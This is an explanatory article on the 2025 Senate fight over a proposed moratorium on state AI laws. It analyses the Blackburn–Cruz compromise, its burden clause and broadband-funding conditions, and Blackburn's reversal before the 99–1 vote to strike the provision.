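# The Blackburn–Cruz Compromise and the Senate's 99–1 Vote to Strike the Moratorium on State AI Laws

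## What was the moratorium, and why did its backers need Marsha Blackburn?

In the spring and early summer of 2025, the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws about artificial intelligence. The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax-and-spending package that was President Donald Trump's main legislative priority. The moratorium's chief sponsor in the Senate was Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee. On June 29, Cruz agreed on a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned against the longer one. Blackburn abandoned the agreement the next day, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the whole provision.

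The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. States may regulate companies that do business within their borders, and where their rules differ, Congress can replace them with a single national standard, as it did for food labels in 1990. The moratorium would have overridden state laws without putting a federal standard in their place, something Congress had "never really done before", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

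Estimates of how many state laws the moratorium would affect varied. The Markup reported that Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, while the advocacy group Public Citizen thought the moratorium would probably override more than 200 state laws. The figures may differ partly because nobody had settled what counts as a law about AI.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

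The House version passed on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It was a plain ban on states enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for an advocacy group that lobbied against the moratorium, noted that automated decision systems included any process derived from statistics or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. Haykel thought the wording could reach social media algorithms and parts of state privacy laws.

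The House text exempted laws whose main purpose was to ease the adoption of AI, laws that imposed criminal penalties, and generally applicable laws, which cover conduct regardless of the technology used. States could still pass AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, doubted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) that many would bother if they could not enforce them. The laws she listed as at risk included Colorado's duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI.

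The ban faced a procedural problem in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation lets a bill pass by simple majority, but the Byrd rule, detailed in the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), limits such a bill to budgetary provisions. Any senator may object to a provision as "extraneous". A provision is extraneous if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to the rest of what it does. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, gives an opinion, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

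A ban on enforcing state laws involves no spending, but the House had placed its ban beside a $500 million appropriation for modernizing federal computer systems. The *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the appropriation's text. The ban's drafters seemed to be preparing to argue that fewer state laws would help the Commerce Department buy AI. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* predicted that critics would find this argument contrived.

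Cruz's revised text, which he released on June 5 and Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described the next day, added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for internet access. A state could receive a share only if it paused its AI regulations. The Byrd rule usually allows rules about grant eligibility as "terms and conditions", so the pause now had a budgetary form. The Senate text also dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties, as Haykel pointed out.

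Even so, many insiders expected the parliamentarian to throw it out, but she approved it on June 21. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that he had "never seen that before" in his career on Capitol Hill. By then the bill called the moratorium a "temporary pause", as Axios (2025) reported on June 23. The parliamentarian reopened the question on June 26, Cruz's staff revised the text, and she cleared it again.

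Formally, Cruz's version left the choice to each state. The committee said that only states taking the new money would have to agree to the pause, but Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition applied to the entire BEAD program. Montana and New York stood to receive similar sums from BEAD, but by Obsolete's figures the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. Conservatives who wanted to restrain California and New York had designed an offer that rural Republican states would find hardest to refuse. The law professor Gabe Weil added that in many states a governor could accept alone and bind the state for years after leaving office.

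### The case for a pause and the case against it

Supporters objected first to the cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected their statements. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called the patchwork of state rules "a complete barrier to entry" for companies with small budgets. The Consumer Technology Association wanted to give Congress time to write a single national framework. According to S&P Global, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI, told colleagues that Congress should be responsible for most AI deployment because it is interstate commerce, and that entrepreneurs would suffer most without a pause. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also backed the pause. Others stressed foreign competition.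 "We're in a race with China to lead the future of artificial intelligence," Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an industry-aligned group, told The Texas Tribune.

Supporters' frequent claim that the state laws conflicted is weak. Obsolete's reporter asked Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a prominent defender of the moratorium, for two state AI laws that no company could obey at once. Chilson cited the 57 definitions of AI in state legislation but no actual contradiction. The complaint about cost still holds, since a small firm has to find out which of the 57 definitions apply to it. Haykel, who opposed the moratorium, accepted that preemption could in principle spare startups that expense.

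The main objection was that the moratorium would block state laws before there were federal ones to replace them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the *New York Times* that without a plan for federal action it would bring "the worst of both worlds," with states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop. Obernolte himself had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Nick Brown, Washington's attorney general, conceded that Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws but argued that it should not do so while there were no federal protections.

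Much of the case for the moratorium therefore depended on whether Congress would legislate once the states had stopped. Its record on privacy was not encouraging. California passed its data privacy law in 2018 amid similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and by 2025 Congress had still not passed a national one. Supporters could fairly answer that ten years was a long time, but the moratorium's text did not require Congress to pass a law in that period.

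### Counting the opponents

Many state officials objected, including many Republicans. Attorneys general sent the first letter, in May. Inside Privacy and Obsolete both report 40 signers. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported 49, which appears to be a mistake. Blackburn later counted 37 "state" attorneys general in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. The other three signers were probably from outside the fifty states.

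A letter from 260 state legislators, with members from every state, followed on June 3. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* breaks the total down into 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a joint letter on behalf of states, cities and counties, dated June 26. A day later, 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders, praising the bill but asking them to remove this one provision (Republican Governors, 2025). The signers included Bill Lee of Tennessee and the governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of Senate majority leader John Thune and House speaker Mike Johnson.

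None of these people had a vote in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47. Opponents planned to strike the provision during the vote-a-rama, the marathon session in which senators may force votes on any number of amendments to a budget bill. If every Democrat voted to strike, opponents would need four Republicans to join them, because three would produce a 50–50 tie and an amendment fails on a tie.

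The Texas Tribune named four Republicans among the most ardent critics: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Blackburn. Hawley had vowed on Steve Bannon's podcast to get the moratorium out of the bill, and Paul said he would support an amendment to remove it. With those four opposed, the backers were one vote short. Winning over Blackburn would have given them just enough votes, but they could still have lost, because John Cornyn, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also voiced concern.

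The larger bill was almost as vulnerable. Paul and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against advancing it on June 28. A third Republican "no" would have left a tie for Vice President JD Vance to break, and a fourth would have defeated the bill, although PYMNTS's *Senate Reaches Compromise on State AI Law Moratorium* (2025) said one more loss could be fatal. Leaders therefore had a reason to settle Blackburn's complaint before the voting began.

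### What Blackburn wanted to protect

Blackburn was a plausible person to bargain with because she did not object to preemption itself. While chairing a Senate hearing on deepfakes on May 21, she said that until Congress had passed a preemptive federal law, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* (2025). She repeated the point on June 18 at an event with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, saying that the country needed a national standard but that the states were "standing in the gap" until it had one. Cantwell (2025) published the transcript as *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*. Blackburn also thought a reconciliation bill was the wrong place for such a policy. On June 25 she sent Thune a letter opposing the provision, and Hawley reportedly signed it too.

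The state law she mentioned most was the ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security. It amended a 1984 Tennessee statute that already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) added the voice, defined as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. Every individual, famous or not, has a property right in all four.

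Under the Act, anyone who knowingly uses a person's voice or likeness to advertise or raise funds without consent can be sued. So can anyone who publishes, performs or distributes a voice or likeness knowing that its owner did not authorize the use, even if nothing is for sale. The Act also covers anyone who distributes an algorithm, software or other technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not agreed.

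A record company that has an exclusive contract with an artist may bring the suit itself. The right lasts for at least ten years after a person's death. After that, it ends if the heirs go two years without using it commercially, though keeping a recording on sale counts as use. The Act exempts news and sports coverage, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting appearances, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

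Nashville's musicians wanted the law because the old one did not adequately cover voice cloning. The Tennessee Governor's Office's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024) says the earlier statute did not specifically address AI services that let users make fake works in another person's voice. It also says the state's music industry accounts for more than 61,000 jobs and $5.8 billion of economic output. Record labels, songwriters' societies and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and both chambers passed it unanimously, as the legal scholar Rothman (2024) noted in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*. At Blackburn's May hearing, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the country singer Martina McBride testified that her voice was "at the center of my art form" and now at risk. She was there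 to support the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill with the same aim, which Blackburn had introduced with three other senators.

Blackburn's other concern was children. She told the same hearing that reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children involving generative AI had risen by 1,325 percent from 2023 to 2024. She was a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which Congress had not passed, and argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws protecting children online.

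Cruz replied that her fears rested on a misreading. "The text as written does not impact in any way the Elvis Act," he told Privacy Daily on June 26 (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*). The statute partly supports him. Cantwell's summary had listed the ELVIS Act among laws at risk because they "specifically call out AI", but the act never uses the words "artificial intelligence", and most of its rules would apply equally to a human impressionist. That argument is weaker for the rule about tools, which imposes civil liability on people who distribute certain algorithms. Civil liability was among the burdens that the pause would have kept states from placing on AI systems. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had warned on June 18 that technology companies would use such openings to contest even ordinary consumer protection cases if the product had an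 AI component.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she would probably stay with Cruz if he was right about the ELVIS Act. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, accepted the need for uniform rules, but Blackburn had told him the wording might deny artists protection, and he was trying to get her and Cruz to settle the matter.

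## What did the five-year compromise say, and would its exceptions have worked?

Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a text on Sunday, June 29. The Congressional Record (2025) prints it in full as amendment 2602. Blackburn said she was "pleased" that Cruz had accepted exclusions for laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", as Gross (2025) reported in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, called the text a pragmatic compromise, according to Insurance Journal.

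The amendment kept most of the Senate text. A state that accepted any of the new $500 million still had to stop enforcing its AI laws, but for five years instead of ten. The five years would have started when the bill became law, regardless of when the state took the money, so a state that waited until the summer of 2028 to take it would have given up only about two years of enforcement.

The compromise also changed the exceptions. States could still enforce laws that put no substantive requirements on AI. They could enforce substantive requirements, which included design standards, documentation, civil liability and taxes, only if these came from federal law or a generally applicable law. Blackburn obtained a list of examples of generally applicable laws, which covered unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity (a person's control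 over the commercial use of their identity) and protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". The list also mentioned "any necessary documentation for enforcement", presumably so that a state could demand the records it needed for a likeness case.

The compromise added the words "without undue or disproportionate burden" (the burden clause) to the same sentence. That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published Arnold and Bullock's (2025) commentary on the new text, *The AI Moratorium*. They pointed out that the earlier draft had exempted generally applicable laws without any such test, and concluded that the compromise would most likely not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

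### Where the burden clause attaches

The disputed sentence exempts requirements that come from "a generally applicable law or regulation, such as" a law on one of the listed subjects, "or a body of common law". Common law is the law that judges build up case by case, including the rules on negligence and fraud. The sentence limits the exemption to laws "that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI systems, in order to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation". This means the law must have an aim wider than AI and must not burden AI more than it should in pursuing that aim.

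Grammatically, the qualifier could apply to every law in the sentence or only to the nearest phrase, "a body of common law". Under the first reading, a state's child safety or likeness law is exempt only if it passes the burden test. Under the second, the listed laws are exempt no matter how heavily they burden AI.

Arnold and Bullock gave two reasons to think the test covers the whole list. The first is the comma after "common law", which separates the qualifier from the nearest noun. American courts treat such a comma as a sign, though not an infallible one, that the qualifier applies to everything before it. The second is that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so the drafters had little reason to apply the test to common law alone and not to statutes on deepfakes.

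The sentence's closing words support the same reading, because they refer to the purposes of "the law or regulation", a phrase that matches the opening of the sentence better than it matches "a body of common law". Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, quoted the sentence without the comma after "common law", so anyone who relied on that copy would have missed the critics' best grammatical argument.

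*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal. It said that the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable law, including consumer protection, civil rights law and common-law remedies, and that the new list merely named a few kinds of it. It rejected the critics' reading of the burden clause and predicted the opposite abuse, that states would "contort" the exception to regulate AI "without calling it such".

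R Street offered no grammatical argument, and its account gives the burden clause no purpose. If the amendment only clarified an existing exemption, the list alone would have been enough. A fear of disguised AI regulation would explain why someone added the clause, but only if the clause limits the listed laws, as the critics argued.

Even on the reading that favored Blackburn, the amendment subjected common-law remedies to a burden test, although R Street itself counted them as already exempt. The labor federation AFL-CIO called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the ten-year version for this reason, in a statement that Cantwell's staff collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

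### Running the ELVIS Act through the clause

If the burden clause qualifies only common law, the ELVIS Act is very probably safe, because rights of publicity and the protection of voice and likeness are both on the list. The list gives examples of generally applicable law, so a court could hold that a law on a listed subject must also be generally applicable to be exempt. The Act would probably pass that test, since it never mentions AI.

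If the clause qualifies the whole list, a court would have to ask how much the Act burdens AI. Arnold and Bullock thought that laws of this kind "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs" and that AI companies would bear nearly all of the effect. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, wrote that the deal "arguably" still blocked such laws. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) called the exceptions "meaningless". Gross, however, reported that Tennessee could keep enforcing the Act.

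Arnold and Bullock's description does not fit most of the Act, which covers human impressionists as well as software. When a company publishes a fake song, the Act governs the company's conduct, not the software that made the song, so the pause might not have applied in the first place.

Their description does fit the rule against distributing tools whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person. Most of the tools the rule covers today probably use AI, and the rule makes their distributors civilly liable, so it would have needed the exemption.

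Whether the tool rule passes depends on what "disproportionate" means, and the amendment gave no standard for judging it. The rule could fail if the test is whether the burden falls mainly on AI, because AI developers would bear most of it in practice, even though the text treats all technologies alike. If a judge instead weighed the burden against the harm, Tennessee would have a good case, because the rule's purpose, protecting a person's identity, is much older than voice cloning. The word "or" in "undue or disproportionate" weakened the state's position, since a company could concede that a burden was justified and still object that it fell mainly on AI.

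The text also favored Tennessee because the pause applied to a state or a "political subdivision thereof" that tried to "enforce" a law, while the ELVIS Act gives artists and record companies their own right to sue. The amendment left open whether a state court "enforces" a law when it awards damages to a singer.

Arnold and Bullock were probably right to worry about the tool rule but too pessimistic about the rest of the Act. Their more modest prediction, that companies would test the question in court, seems likely to be correct.

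### Laws aimed openly at AI

The exceptions would have done less for laws that apply only to AI, including many meant to protect children. Cantwell's release mentioned two proposals. Minnesota legislators wanted to bar companion chatbot platforms from letting minors use them for "recreational purposes", and New York legislators wanted chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline information when a conversation turned to self-harm.

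Child online safety was on Blackburn's list, but a chatbot rule is hard to describe as generally applicable. A later commentary from the Institute for Law & AI found very little agreement among experts on what that phrase means in AI preemption, beyond the idea that such a law does not single out AI. By that standard, both proposals fail before the burden clause even applies. A state could reply that every child safety law counts as generally applicable because the category is on the list. If a court accepted this but applied the burden clause to the whole list, New York's rule would hardly impose an undue burden, since displaying a hotline number costs little, but only AI companies would bear it. Minnesota's outright ban would be harder to defend on both counts.

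Texas, Cruz's own state, had a similar problem. It had approved legislation against using AI to create child pornography or to encourage self-harm, Insurance Journal noted. A judge would be unlikely to call the ban on child pornography an undue burden, but Texas would still have had to persuade the judge that a rule written for AI was generally applicable, or that the amendment's list made it so.

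Cantwell's longest argument concerned social media. The algorithms that choose what a child sees next could count as automated decision systems, so she expected Meta and TikTok to invoke the burden clause in pending lawsuits. In one of these, dozens of state attorneys general allege that Meta designed its platforms to addict teenagers. Her worry is reasonable for suits that states bring, but less convincing for the suits on her list that families brought, because the pause restrained only states and their subdivisions.

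Cantwell's robocall example shows how broadly the definitions might be read. Since 1981, Arkansas has prohibited telemarketers from using automated systems to dial numbers and play recorded messages. Cantwell argued that such a system counts as AI because it can dial without a human. The amendment borrowed an existing federal definition of AI, roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. A machine that dials through a list of numbers does not obviously meet that definition.

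A modern dialer that predicts when people will answer comes much closer. A telemarketer using one could argue that Arkansas's law is neither generally applicable nor proportionate, because it restricts automatic dialing but permits dialing by hand. Arkansas could answer that robocall laws deal with unfair practices, which were on the list. Cantwell was probably wrong that the amendment would have eliminated these laws, but it would have given some telemarketers a new defense.

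Many other laws in her release had little or no help from the list:

- Colorado, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis prohibit landlords from using algorithms to set rents.
- California requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data, and Maine forbids companies to pass off a chatbot as a human.
- Washington, Montana and Arizona impose civil liability or penalties for undisclosed deepfakes of political candidates.
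- Seventeen states let consumers opt out of automated profiling. Tennessee and Texas are among them.

The laws on deepfakes of candidates might have qualified as protections of a person's likeness, and Maine's law as a rule against deception, if a court overlooked that they target AI. The profiling rules are part of broader privacy laws, and privacy was not on the list of exceptions. Arnold and Bullock thought the burden clause might remove an exemption that data protection and facial recognition laws had under the earlier wording.

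### Would states have had to prove anything?

The amendment has no rule on who must prove whether a state law poses an undue burden, so courts would have had to supply one. Axios (2025) incorrectly described the new language as "requiring states to prove" that their laws posed no such burden. A coalition of more than 130 organizations described it in nearly the same way, and Cantwell extended the supposed duty to school districts, parents and consumers.

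Courts might have required states to show that their child safety and likeness laws qualified for the exception, as critics feared, because courts often expect whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies. But a company that asks a court to block a state law normally has to make its own case first. The closest the compromise itself came to putting such a duty on states was requiring any state that took the new money to certify that it was complying with the pause.

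Who could sue also mattered. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), an earlier commentary with the same main title, concluded that private companies could "probably" enforce the pause. The provision flatly barred a participating state from enforcing its AI laws, and it did not make the loss of federal money the only remedy. Courts had allowed private suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, notably the Supreme Court in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992).

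*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explains that a company expecting a state to sue could have asked a federal court to declare the state's law unenforceable. If the state had already sued, the company could have raised the pause as a defense.

Other commentators thought that only the Commerce Department could enforce the pause. Their argument was fair, because the pause was a condition of a grant and companies are not parties to the grant agreement. Arnold and Bullock thought the text did let companies sue, and that this broke the Byrd rule because a right for companies outside the agreement is not a term of the grant. They recommended making the loss of the new BEAD money the only penalty, but the amendment included no such limit.

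If they were right about private suits, no official could have fully protected a state law from challenge. A sympathetic Commerce Department might have left Tennessee alone, but any company facing a claim from the state could still have challenged the law under the burden clause.

### How much broadband money was at risk?

Cruz's office said in June that the condition applied "only to the unobligated $500M" and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disagreed, concluding that the bill exposed the entire $42.45 billion to the condition. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), two researchers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, reached the same conclusion, with some hedging, in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally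 Flawed*.

All of them were reading earlier drafts, and the June 29 text met some of their objections. Cantwell had complained that one draft froze money under "this section", meaning the whole BEAD statute. The compromise withheld only "funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)", which was the new $500 million. The certification and the new power to take money back also applied only to states that had accepted some of the $500 million. As written, a state that refused the new money could keep both its existing grant and its AI laws.

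A state that accepted the new money ran a larger risk than Cruz's office acknowledged. If the state then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could "deobligate", or withdraw, "grant funds awarded to" it, and the wording did not limit this to the new money. Utah, for example, had a BEAD allocation of $317 million. If the department had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as BEAD, Utah would have received a little under $4 million. If Utah had accepted and kept enforcing its disclosure rule for generative AI, it would have put the whole $317 million at risk. Arnold and Bullock wrote that this problem remained on June 30.

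Cantwell went further, saying that under the compromise Lutnick could force states to take the new money. She said he could distribute it through BEAD's formula instead of inviting applications, then reject any state broadband plan that left it out. Lutnick had recently revoked some earlier BEAD approvals, which gave him an opportunity to set new terms. He had also written that the bill would create "a single national standard", which is hard to reconcile with an offer that states were free to decline.

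The amendment did not explicitly give Lutnick this power, but it did not rule it out either. It added the $500 million to the general program without explaining how to divide it, and it did not guarantee that a state could turn down the new money and keep the old. Cochrane and Fitzhenry argued that conditions on federal spending work like a contract, so the terms must be clear and a state's consent "truly voluntary". They doubted that new conditions on money already promised would meet that standard. Lutnick might well have lost in court, but a state waiting to build its broadband network could have found it easier to give way than to sue.

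## Why did Blackburn abandon the deal within about a day?

The compromise gave Blackburn a shorter pause and exceptions that named the two kinds of state law she cared about most. She also agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, a newsletter article from the same week.

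Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced KOSA in 2022. It would give social media and similar platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91–3 in 2024, but it died in the House, where leaders thought it threatened free speech (The Record, *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*). In 2025 the bill had to start again in the Commerce Committee, where Cruz, as chairman, scheduled the votes.

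Transformer mentioned this motive in only one sentence and did not describe any promise from Cruz. The motive is still plausible, and it would help explain why Blackburn compromised when her vote might have defeated the moratorium. Defeating it would have protected Tennessee's laws, but she would then have had to ask a favor of Cruz, the chairman she had just beaten.

### Sunday night to Monday night

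The new text came out late on Sunday, June 29. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written it "without our input", in a statement that Cantwell's staff included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Arnold and Bullock published their criticism of the burden clause the same night. On Monday, advocacy groups brought it to Senate leaders' attention, according to Transformer.

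More than 130 organizations also signed a letter to the Senate on Monday. MacKenzie announced the letter in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind it. The coalition argued that states had written many recent child safety laws in response to algorithms and AI. It said these laws would fall outside the exceptions because they burden AI "by design". It thought the ELVIS Act would probably fall outside them too.

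The letter misstated what states would have to prove and still warned of states being beholden to technology companies "for a decade", although the new pause lasted five years. But Blackburn would have found its signers hard to ignore. They included ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents campaigning for KOSA, and the Society of Composers & Lyricists. Earlier in the campaign, Blackburn had shared a letter against the ten-year moratorium from about 140 children's safety organizations. Encode, an AI policy group, had led that letter with Common Sense Media and others. Many of her allies were now telling her that the deal did not protect the people she had made it for.

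Pressure from the right began the same morning. Nguyen's article for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, gives the most detailed account. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the advocacy group Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*. Davis wanted the first hour of the show. Bannon had assumed that Blackburn's agreement settled the matter, but Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original".

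Davis then went on the show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject what he called "AI amnesty" for large technology companies, as AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) also reported. When Davis went off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. Bannon said he promised her calls and text messages from his audience and told her, "don't think you have to compromise."

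By 2 p.m. a lobbyist with Republican connections had heard that Blackburn would offer an amendment to strip the moratorium. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had withdrawn from the deal. He later said she had just told him. A Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. Her office confirmed the withdrawal at about 8 p.m., less than a day after the text came out.

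When Axios asked whether Blackburn was negotiating further changes, a spokesperson said she now wanted the provision out of the bill. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove it. At about 9 p.m. Blackburn filed her own with Cantwell as cosponsor, although Cantwell had called the Blackburn–Cruz text "just another giveaway to tech companies". Cruz did not concede that night, telling Punchbowl News that "the night is young", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

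### Blackburn's reasons

In a statement on Monday evening, Blackburn thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress could not block state protections until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework. She repeated most of this after the vote in her office's press release, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

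She was blunter about Congress on the Senate floor on July 1. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, quotes her as saying, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." The states had passed laws of their own, but Congress, she pointed out, had not passed an online privacy law, the NO FAKES Act, or the COPIED Act, a bill about tracing the origin of digital content.

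Of the two reasons, only the objection to the wording can explain why Blackburn changed her mind, because critics raised the problem with the burden clause after she made the deal. Her argument about Congress is a good one against the moratorium, but it would have ruled out the compromise from the start. She had already made it in May and June, and it was just as true on Sunday, when she accepted a five-year pause with no federal law in place.

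### The wording and the pressure from the right

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who heads IAPP's Washington office, gave the clearest account in which the wording was decisive. Zweifel-Keegan thought, writing the following week, that the coalition's letter appeared to have prompted the reversal and that Blackburn withdrew when Cruz would not remove the burden clause. If so, she tried to repair the deal before abandoning it, and her complaint about the wording was not just an excuse.

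Zweifel-Keegan gave neither a source nor a reason for Cruz's refusal. Cruz may have feared, as the R Street Institute did, that states would pass off AI regulation as something else if nothing limited the exceptions. Transformer also described the wording as decisive, and gave much of the credit for the result to the Institute for Law & AI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Those groups had worked against the moratorium, but the newsletter was not flattering them. On Monday it had said that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight, a claim it had to retract within a day.

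It is still odd that Blackburn's office accepted the clause, since she had spent the weekend negotiating the text. Her staff may have thought it limited only common law, which is a possible but probably weaker reading. Common Sense Media's complaint suggests another explanation, that nobody showed the draft to the outside groups most likely to spot the problem.

Most of the evidence that Bannon and Davis changed Blackburn's mind comes from the two men themselves, who both wanted the credit. Davis told The Verge that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators". This is his own figure, and it covers senators from across the country. If those contacts had been divided evenly among Republican senators alone, each office would have received about 170, though Blackburn's may have received far more or far fewer.

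Blackburn's office was not neutral either, since few senators would want voters to think a podcaster had changed their vote. Her spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded Blackburn to leave the deal, but only after The Verge's article came out. As Nguyen reported it, Cook did not dispute that Bannon and Blackburn had spoken.

Some of the evidence supports Bannon's account. He announced the withdrawal two hours before Blackburn did, while a Republican aide was denying it, so he evidently knew her decision in advance. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge that events had "basically" gone the way Bannon and Davis described. Van Beek's organization had signed the coalition's letter, so he was giving others credit that his own side could have claimed. But Van Beek may have been thinking of the whole vote, including the Republicans who changed position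 later that night, and Bannon could have known Blackburn's decision without causing it.

On Sunday Blackburn had spoken of protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", but by Monday evening she had replaced the third group with "conservatives". Davis used a similar list when he accused AI companies of stealing copyrights, harming kids and canceling conservatives. Blackburn may have been addressing Bannon's audience, though IAPP's Zweifel-Keegan counted all three groups among her existing legislative priorities.

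The two explanations are compatible. Davis complained that the compromise's text was worse than the original, and the Consumer Federation of America reached the same conclusion that day. Bannon, by his own account, offered Blackburn support and did not threaten her. The legal criticism gave her a reason to abandon the deal, and the promise of backing from Trump's own supporters made it less risky to break with a Republican chairman over Trump's main bill.

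The explanations would have predicted different outcomes only if Cruz had agreed to delete the burden clause. In that case, if Zweifel-Keegan is right, Blackburn would probably have kept to the deal, while Bannon and Davis would have kept urging her to drop it. The wording probably better explains why she left. Bannon's support may help explain why she moved straight to striking the whole provision instead of holding out for another draft.

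### What the reversal cost KOSA

In July 2025 many people in Washington expected Blackburn's reversal to hurt the chances of KOSA, the bill she most wanted. Sources told Axios that the reversal could complicate KOSA's path in both chambers. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said it had "frozen whatever momentum was left", because both House members and senators would now trust Blackburn less. Zweifel-Keegan thought KOSA and the NO FAKES Act had become much less likely to advance before the next Congress, and reported that leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with her.

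Not everyone thought the episode had weakened Blackburn. A senior Democratic staffer told Axios that the 99–1 vote had exposed Cruz's weakness as chairman. Blackburn said she remained "fully committed" to working with Cruz on KOSA.

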